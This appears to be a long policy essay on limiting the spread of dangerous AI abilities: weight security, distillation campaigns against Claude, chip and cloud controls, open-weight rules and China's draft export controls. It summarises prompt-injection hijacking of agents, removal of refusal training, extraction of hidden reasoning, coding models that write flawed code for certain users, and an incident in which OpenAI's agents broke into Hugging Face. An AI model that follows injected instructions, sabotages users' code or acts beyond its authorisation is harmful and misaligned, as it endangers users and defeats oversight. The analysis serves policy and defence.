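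A rival may also release an equivalent model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than three months later, although it may not match Mythos Preview overall. A developer that had set fixed dates for widening access would have been late. It is better to test each new open-weight model on the restricted tasks and widen access one function at a time. When Kimi K3 appeared, there was little point in refusing to help defenders with the simpler steps it could do, but there was good reason to keep restricting full control of a browser, which it never achieved.

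The worst failure is a leak of the weights, which ends the developer's control. Large unexplained transfers from the developer's storage are one sign. Another is a run of attacks on flaws that programme members have found but not yet repaired, although this could also mean that someone has stolen the list of flaws. That list now covers tens of thousands of unrepaired flaws and would be valuable even to an attacker without AI. Anthropic withholds the details of many unrepaired flaws and publishes only a digital fingerprint, which lets it prove later that it knew of them. If the weights leak, the developer should immediately give the restricted functions to every defender it can reach, since the attackers will already have them.

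## Protecting models from theft and copying, and controlling chips and cloud computing

Staged access keeps a dangerous ability restricted only while outsiders cannot get an equivalent model another way. They might steal the weights, train their own model on the original's answers, or obtain enough computing power to build one themselves. Developers and governments can make each of these routes more expensive, but the time they gain depends on how fast costs are falling anyway.

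### Guarding the weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out the best-known scale for protecting model weights, which rates a developer's security by the strongest attacker the developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What such an attacker might have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
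| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on routine business | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the best intelligence services, with the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A government can use the scale to match a model's protection to the likely thieves. Level 3 may be enough if the government mainly fears criminals. A model that could attack hardened systems would also attract foreign intelligence services, and keeping them out takes level 4 or 5. RAND doubted that any company could reach level 5 without government help and years of work.

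Most of the measures are routine. The developer keeps fewer copies of the weights, gives fewer people access to them, and pays outsiders to try to steal them. A cap on outgoing data is one of the more effective measures because weights are so large. If a developer let only 100 gigabytes a day leave the computers holding a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro (5.6 terabytes), a thief would need 56 days to copy it, or 14 after heavy compression, and someone should notice in that time. The cap would barely affect customers, since the answers they receive are mostly text.

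Companies publish little about how well they protect their model weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had capped outgoing data and required two people to approve access to weights. It aimed these measures at criminals and most other private attackers, and did not claim they would stop a government that specifically targeted it. Outsiders largely have to trust such statements, though the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord could check them.

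Some models have leaked through people the developer trusted with a copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a model that Mistral had supplied early. Partners in a staged-access programme should therefore use the model through the developer's service and never receive the weights.

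A model is also worth stealing before its release. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, notes that unreleased models are often the most capable, and that spies could sabotage them during training as well as copy them. It recommends that intelligence agencies warn developers about attacks on them, that security agencies publish guidelines, and that one federal agency take the lead. The government also needs to know what these models can do, or it may learn of a dangerous ability only after a foreign service has stolen the model.

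### Trade secrets and the cases at Google and OpenAI

The two best-known espionage cases of 2026 concern information about how companies build AI, and prosecutors have not alleged that anyone took a model's weights. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Ding had pasted confidential material on Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

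In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. The device was behind a television, plugged into a USB port, according to Asianet Newsable. No court has convicted him. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called the case evidence of how far people will go to overtake American companies, but he did not say that a foreign state was behind it.

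A cap on outgoing data would not have stopped either man, because a description of a training method fits on a few pages. To protect ideas, a company has to limit who knows what, watch for uploads to personal accounts and search its meeting rooms. These measures slow research because people solve problems faster when they can discuss them freely, so a sensible company would reserve the strictest rules for the weights and the few methods that a rival could not easily work out alone.

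### How answers become training data

Distillation requires no break-in, only a great many prompts. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explain the main uses in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026):

- *Examples to imitate.* The strong model solves thousands of programming tasks, say, and the weaker one learns to produce similar solutions.
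- *Reasoning.* The strong model writes out its steps, which teach more than the final answer does. American developers usually hide these steps, so copiers look for prompts that make the model reveal them.
- *Cleaning.* The strong model removes errors and duplicates from data that the developer already has.
- *Grading.* In reinforcement learning, the weaker model tries a problem many times and the strong model judges which attempts worked.

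Developers do all of this legitimately with their own models, and researchers do it with open ones. American companies object when a competitor uses their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
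|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and ways to steer around politically sensitive questions | Account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Account data matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools over many steps | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

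Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot has since denied developing its models through distillation. In September, China's commerce ministry rejected the American claims as groundless and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders cannot check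 its attributions.

On 8 September, American security agencies accused six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot after finding related activity among more than 15,000 users and linking a core group of them to people connected with the company (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

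Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to prove that copying shaped a model. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 claimed to be Claude in a notable share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That suggests Claude's writing was in the training data, but it does not show how the writing got there or how much it helped. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, complained of a lack of evidence. The timing also weakens Kratsios's claim, because Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, though Moonshot could still have copied older Claude models.

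### How much of a rival's progress distillation explains

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. He thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model, because his institute trained its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens of such examples.

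A third of Lambert's total would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. CNAS overstates the difference when it argues that even a third would be larger by orders of magnitude. The three companies' shares were also very unequal. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax got 130 to 325 billion tokens, while DeepSeek got only 1.5 to 3.8 billion, less than it had used for R1. Lambert expected DeepSeek's tokens to make a negligible difference. The published numbers therefore support a strong claim about MiniMax, a moderate one about Moonshot and hardly any about DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek also used accounts that Anthropic missed.

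Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate the benefit of distillation using models whose makers have described their training. When DeepSeek used R1 to teach smaller models, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%, so a much smaller copy loses a great deal. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company do several times more with its computing power over a broad range of tasks. It doubts that this would make up for having a tenth of competitors' computing power, which is roughly the position of many Chinese developers.

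If "several times" means threefold and training costs fall sixfold a year, distillation saves about seven months. That fits ChinaTalk's estimate of how much time Chinese developers gain by following American ones, but both figures are rough.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, and his *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that it is becoming less so. Imitating good answers gets a model started in a new subject, such as advanced physics. Most later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and a developer needs its own computers for that. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that good open-weight models can now serve as teachers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that the effect has been oversold. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese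 AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation completely would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for giants such as ByteDance with plenty of their own data.

Remler and Hayum reply that companies in a fierce market would not keep paying for something that didn't work. But companies also pay for modest advantages, so this is better evidence that distillation helps than that it is essential. They concede that nobody can measure the effect directly. Doing so would require training the same large model with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

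For a government concerned with one dangerous ability, the average benefit of copying may matter less than what a rival can copy in a single subject, where Epoch AI expects much larger savings. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai extracted hacking skills from leading American models to build GLM-5.3. If so, safeguards against hacking requests did not prevent the copying, which weakens the suggestion that Kimi K3 fell short on the hardest attacks because Claude would not demonstrate them.

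### Making copying harder

Anthropic reported on 12 October that new defences had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90% to 99%, though *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the evidence as early. The defences mainly protect Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic controls how that reasoning can move between accounts, uses a two-stage filter to detect attempts to extract it, and limits or bans persistent offenders, whom it also charges for blocked requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

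The figure counts only copying that Anthropic can recognise, so a campaign disguised as normal work would make the defences look more successful than they are. Some copying may also have moved to other companies' models. Anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's defences were looser. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical evidence supports this. If it is true, one company's defences can send copiers to a competitor without reducing total copying much.

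Anthropic has turned away significant revenue. Its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applied to each request, a service with 100 million requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Honest users suffer more when they don't know that a filter has acted. In June, after criticism of hidden restrictions in Fable, Anthropic began showing users when it had refused a request or passed it to a weaker model. However, WinBuzzer (2026) reports that visible safeguards also let attackers see where the filter is.

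CNAS wants companies to cooperate because each sees only part of a campaign. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon receives the request and promises not to share it with Anthropic. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass requests on to many models and can hide who sent them. Chinese resellers sell access through fraudulent accounts, and one lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary business expense. In all these cases, whoever runs the model still sees the prompt.

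Remler and Hayum therefore recommend that American developers, cloud providers and routing services share warning signs through a common forum. Members would convert suspicious prompts into digital fingerprints and compare them without revealing the text, as technology companies already do with terrorist videos. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would confirm that this sharing does not violate competition or privacy law. The National Security Agency would tell companies who is behind suspicious accounts, and CAISI would write guidance for smaller developers.

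OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging some of this information in April through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scheme is inexpensive and worth trying, but copiers can use a model to reword each prompt, which may change its fingerprint. Payment details and the timing of requests across accounts are probably more reliable signs of copying.

CNAS also proposes penalties:

- The Commerce Department would put foreign resellers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Diplomats would press the places that host them, particularly Hong Kong and Singapore, and the Treasury would warn banks about their payments.
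- The president would declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to provide AI services to named offenders. Resellers would face financial sanctions first, and Chinese developers would follow if they did not stop.
- Congress would pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which requires a public list of offenders and authorises sanctions, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access to controlled chips and models over the internet.

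Penalties would work better against a company such as Alibaba, which does business abroad, than against a reseller that can reopen under a new name. In December 2024, Microsoft sued sellers of stolen access to its AI services, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren doubted that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese developers, and Beijing has promised countermeasures. Even successful penalties would leave a gap, because once one company has copied an ability and published its own model's weights, every other developer can legally learn from that model.

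### What chip controls can reach

The US Commerce Department has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it restricts the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build much of that machinery, have similar rules. In January 2026 the US relaxed some of its rules and began considering sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, case by case. It still barred the newest chips, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the ban, and of using others in Thailand.

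Access to chips limits who can train frontier models because training needs thousands of chips at once, as it did even for DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more of their computing power for experiments than for final training, so a chip shortage also slows the research behind the next model.

Serving a model to the public takes many chips too. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users a few days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that an eight-chip server can hold 100 conversations at once. A company with a million people using its model at once would need 80,000 chips. An order that large would be hard for a seller to overlook, but a criminal gang needs only one server, which it can rent by the hour.

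Chip controls can slow a foreign company that would train and publish a dangerous model, but they do almost nothing to stop a person who has already downloaded one, because smaller models run on an ordinary gaming card.

### Checking cloud customers

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them in another country, so that no chips cross a controlled border. Customer checks are meant to prevent this. A cloud provider confirms who the customer is, who owns the company and where the payment comes from, then monitors how much computing the customer uses. It can do most of this without reading anyone's data, because a job that runs on thousands of linked chips for weeks looks quite different from an ordinary website.

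American law required little of this in 2026. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training very powerful models, but it had not issued a final rule when the administration changed a year later. As of June 2026, according to CNAS, the department did not treat cloud computing or access to a model over the internet as a controlled export. Putting a company on the Entity List might therefore not stop American firms from providing it with either. The Remote Access Security Act was proposed to fix this.

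For now, companies mostly set their own rules for checking customers, and their policies differ. Anthropic refuses service to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere, while OpenAI and Google supplied some in Singapore. A determined customer can set up a front company or split its work among several providers. The main stage of training is hard to split because the chips must constantly exchange results, but generating training data is easy to split. Customer checks are therefore more likely to catch someone training a large model than someone copying one.

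The same gap weakens the chip controls. Every answer a Chinese developer takes from an American model is computed on American chips, which frees the developer's own chips for other work. Lambert thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and expects restrictions on chips to achieve more than any attempt to stop distillation.

### The price of controls, and homemade chips

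Export controls first cost the companies that sell the restricted goods. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and cancelled orders. Companies in allied countries also lose sales. China accounted for more than a third of the 2024 revenue of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, so tightening the rules costs the Netherlands more than it costs most countries that benefit.

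Chip controls can also restrict friendly countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including Switzerland, Poland and India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and said it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. China can also retaliate. In December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need.

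The strongest objection to chip controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Chinese buyers who cannot rely on American chips have a reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, and those sales help Huawei improve. Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the reasoning is sound, and Huawei's announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Chinese software is moving to Chinese chips.

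However, Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, so some of this would have happened without controls. Chinese-made chips have not ended the shortage, as Moonshot's closed sign-up page showed. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about after that.

A country that makes neither chips nor the machines that produce them has little say over these rules, but it can still check who rents the data centres on its soil. If Thailand had required such checks, its officials might have been able to confirm or refute the American claim about Moonshot.

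## Setting rules for models anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can refuse access to it the way chip sellers, cloud companies and developers of closed models can turn a customer away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open weights come with "no undo button". If Hugging Face deleted a model, the people who had already downloaded it would still have it. Publishing a corrected version would not help much, since anyone who wanted the dangerous one would keep it. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, yet people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

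A government therefore has to act before a model is published, or regulate the companies that store and run copies afterwards. Before setting rules, it needs to know how well a developer's precautions still work once other people have the file.

### Which safeguards survive

A closed provider's filters, usage records and account bans sit outside the model, so they don't apply to a model anyone can download. The only precautions left are those trained into the weights.

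Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this does little against a determined person, who can train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken refusals by accident while adapting a model to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Safeguards that protect the user last longer, because the user has no reason to remove them. One example is resistance to hijacking, in which an AI agent may read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follow them. CAISI found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. But OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so the weakness does not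 come from publishing the weights. A government could reasonably require this resistance in any open model its offices use.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising against misuse, because users can't unlock knowledge that the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models of about 7 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models did no better than chance on one type of question about the missing subject, and they lost very little general knowledge. They also largely resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood.

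The filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool. The questions also only approximated real weapons knowledge. It is unclear whether filtering would work as well in a model the size of Kimi K3, which is about 400 times larger and might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

Filtering training data works better for narrow subjects than for broad ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability even though Moonshot had left cybersecurity data out of its training. Much of the knowledge an attacker needs is ordinary programming, which no developer would leave out.

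Researchers are also trying to make safeguards harder to remove. Some train the model so that later harmful training works badly, some try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, and others lock the weights so that only someone with a key can modify them. Özcan and colleagues describe all three approaches as early-stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that major developers have begun to use such techniques, but that the techniques' effect against real attackers remains uncertain. Until recently, each research team chose its own attacks and its own measure of success, so nobody could compare the results. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering.

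OpenAI tested gpt-oss more directly. Before release, its staff tried to make the model dangerous through further training, and they reported that it still did not reach the company's High threshold. This is the right kind of test because it covers what a criminal could turn the model into. But its result can become outdated, since better ways of adapting a model, or letting it reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above those its developer measured. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test as of August 2026.

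A developer can also publish a smaller or older model. Publishing it adds almost no risk if freely downloadable models can already do everything it can. But the comparison has to cover each dangerous ability separately. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, came close to the best closed models on general tests but never took full control of a browser. A closed model with the same general score might be able to, and publishing it would then give everyone a new dangerous ability.

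### European and American law

The European Union has the most detailed law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, are exempt from the first two duties. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably would not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires some large companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

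The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models too. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

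The limit does cover the largest Chinese models. Epoch AI's estimates, cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), put the most heavily trained at about 2 × 10^25 operations. But a fixed limit becomes outdated quickly. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about a ninth of that in two years. A developer could then publish a model with that ability and keep the exemption, unless the Commission stepped in.

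The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, the developer can only take down the official copy. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more realistic. According to Özcan and colleagues, it takes into account how hard it is to monitor a model after release, and calls for developers to concentrate on earlier safeguards and on warning the companies that build on their models.

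American restrictions have fallen mostly on closed models. The export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights because officials judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as *The Open Weight Paradox* notes. The next administration withdrew the whole rule in May 2025. On 12 June 2026, a closed Anthropic model became the first model to face American export controls. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order required a licence for access by any foreign person, even one living in the United States.

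Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets anyone use it, and promised customers access without borders. Lawfare argues that the timing was deliberate. Z.ai must have built the model long before the order, but it could choose when to announce it. The White House testing framework also leaves out open models. American officials have therefore restricted only the models whose developers can cut off a criminal.

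### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, object that the decision to publish a model depends on the company. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an update of R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those scores do not show that R1 was as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

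One proposal is to match openness to evidence of safety. Most models would stay open to everyone. Above a set danger threshold, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as approved scientists get health records from the UK Biobank. Others could study the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they can run it but not download the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous even for sandbox access. Public bodies such as AISI would set the thresholds, and developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results.

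Downloads for credentialed researchers look like the weakest part of this plan, since Meta's first Llama model leaked under a similar arrangement. The sandbox is much safer, but it costs money to run and some research needs the weights. Preparing a safety case would take a larger share of a university's budget than of Google's, so the threshold should be high enough to exempt small models.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* opposes treating open models as riskier in general, and considers it more dangerous for a government to favour one way of releasing AI over another. Tiers based on ability could partly answer this objection, provided that closed models with the same ability are tested too.

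### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

American AI companies want to cooperate against distillation and other threats, but competition law can make cooperation between rivals risky. They have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from penalties for cooperating. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed that companies claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

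The proposal is meant to give businesses an American alternative to Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. The Manhattan Institute blames this partly on American developers, who release open models too irregularly for customers to plan around.

The releases would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to competitors who want to copy the developer's newest work. The Manhattan Institute admits that this leaves a narrow range. Open models are about four months behind closed ones, so an American release would have to be based on a model less than four months old to beat other open models. Models that new earn their developers the most money, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the cyber abilities of such models. A company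 might have to remove those abilities before release, which Moonshot managed only in part.

It is also unclear how much the companies would give up for the protection. They began sharing some information about distillation in April without it, and CNAS wants the Justice Department to confirm that such sharing is legal. If the department did, the companies would have little reason to give up their weights. Congress could ask for less in return, such as tampering tests on every open model they publish.

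### Duties on the companies that host models

Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access, so they can apply the same safeguards as the developer of a closed model. Because the largest open models need expensive servers, many customers will use them through such companies. A government could require safeguards from any company that sells access to a model above a set level of ability. The rule would not cover someone who rents a bare server and runs the model themselves, and only the cloud provider's customer checks might catch them.

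Hugging Face mainly stores files for others to download, so it sees little of what people do with them. It could still refuse to host a very capable model until the developer supplied results from tampering tests, and remove versions that someone advertises as having no safeguards. It already works with the security company Protect AI, whose software scans models for hidden threats and has found problems in thousands of them. These scans protect people who download the files, but they don't test whether a model could help with an attack.

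The hosting site could not check every file thoroughly, since users have uploaded 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone. It would have to test the most capable models and respond to complaints about the rest. People could still pass files to each other or use a site in another country, so these duties would mostly stop casual users. That would help somewhat with abilities that many people might be tempted to misuse, but would do very little against a criminal gang.

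### The argument over a ban

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led some American officials to consider barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. One unnamed source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had lobbied for restrictions, according to Lawfare.

The best argument for such a ban is that the models could put the companies using them at risk. The security firm CrowdStrike found in 2025 that mentioning politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. In June 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. The Manhattan Institute, which describes both studies, says that nobody has publicly shown a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. These findings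 justify keeping untested models out of government offices and power stations, but they are weaker grounds for stopping a furniture shop from using one to answer customers' emails.

A ban on use would barely reduce misuse, because criminals would ignore it. It would also disrupt many honest businesses. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that Chinese models handled close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter in August. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

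On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike, published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Three days later the letter had more than 130 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, according to *KI-Hammer bei Anthropic* (2026).

The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed providers creates its own weak points. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia, for example,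 sells chips to people who run them.

An incident that month supported the point about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff asked a commercial model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked them. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. A programme for verified defenders might have helped, but even for the lowest level of its programme, Anthropic now aims to decide within two days, which is a long time during a break-in.

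Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that protectionist bans would not address his main fears, one of which is an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI for itself. He instead wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

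According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei also rejects the letter's claims that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access favours defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years. The Hugging Face episode is not a counterexample, because a defender can repair software much faster than a country can make and distribute a vaccine.

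David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to hamstring competitors. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, charged that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Anthropic does compete with open-weight models, and compulsory testing could become a ban in practice. If a developer must show that nobody can make its model dangerous by retraining it, a sufficiently capable open model may never pass, whereas a closed one could pass with filters and monitoring. That is the right result for a model that could help create a pandemic, but it would be excessive for one that is only slightly better at finding software flaws than a model people can already download for free.

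Support for testing extends beyond Anthropic. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for compulsory tests of the most advanced models. Representative Ro Khanna, another Democrat, wants the United States to compete by publishing better open models. The two positions are compatible if the tests are quick and the threshold for requiring them is high.

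### If Beijing stops the releases

No American or European rule can recall weights published in China, and this gap is currently very large. If the United States had blocked Amazon's Ergo, anyone could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model, instead.

Chinese developers have good reasons to keep releasing open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. An analyst told Scientific American that a company short of chips can also spread its influence through copies that run on other people's hardware. China's government promotes open AI as a way to help developing countries. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted a Chinese turn towards closed models since January 2025, and that the open releases have continued.

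China's government has started to worry about the AI models its companies give away. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. Nine days later, President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but he also called for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure (The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026)).

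On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, a limit that no released Chinese model had reached by 20 October;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights, as Kimi K3 does;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or amount of use.

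The draft also contains outright bans. One covers AI with strong hacking abilities, including a high success rate at writing and running malicious code or at escaping from a test environment, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The ministry says it is concerned that criminals or hostile groups could use such AI against critical infrastructure, a worry Western governments share.

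CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open weights may be shifting. The details allow a milder reading, because technology that is already public would be exempt and the government promises quick procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). Colville thinks the important question is whether the licences will be more than extra paperwork. Companies could avoid the size test by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion weights. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology rewards developers who rush to release large models before the rules become final.

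Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the size limit, within a few weeks of the draft, so publishing models that large was still possible then. Moonshot left out the cybersecurity data, which fits the proposed prohibition, though it may have had other reasons. Chinese companies will probably keep publishing general-purpose models but hold back more of the hacking ability. Z.ai's next release will be a good test of this forecast, because GLM-5.3 is strongest in the area that the draft would prohibit.

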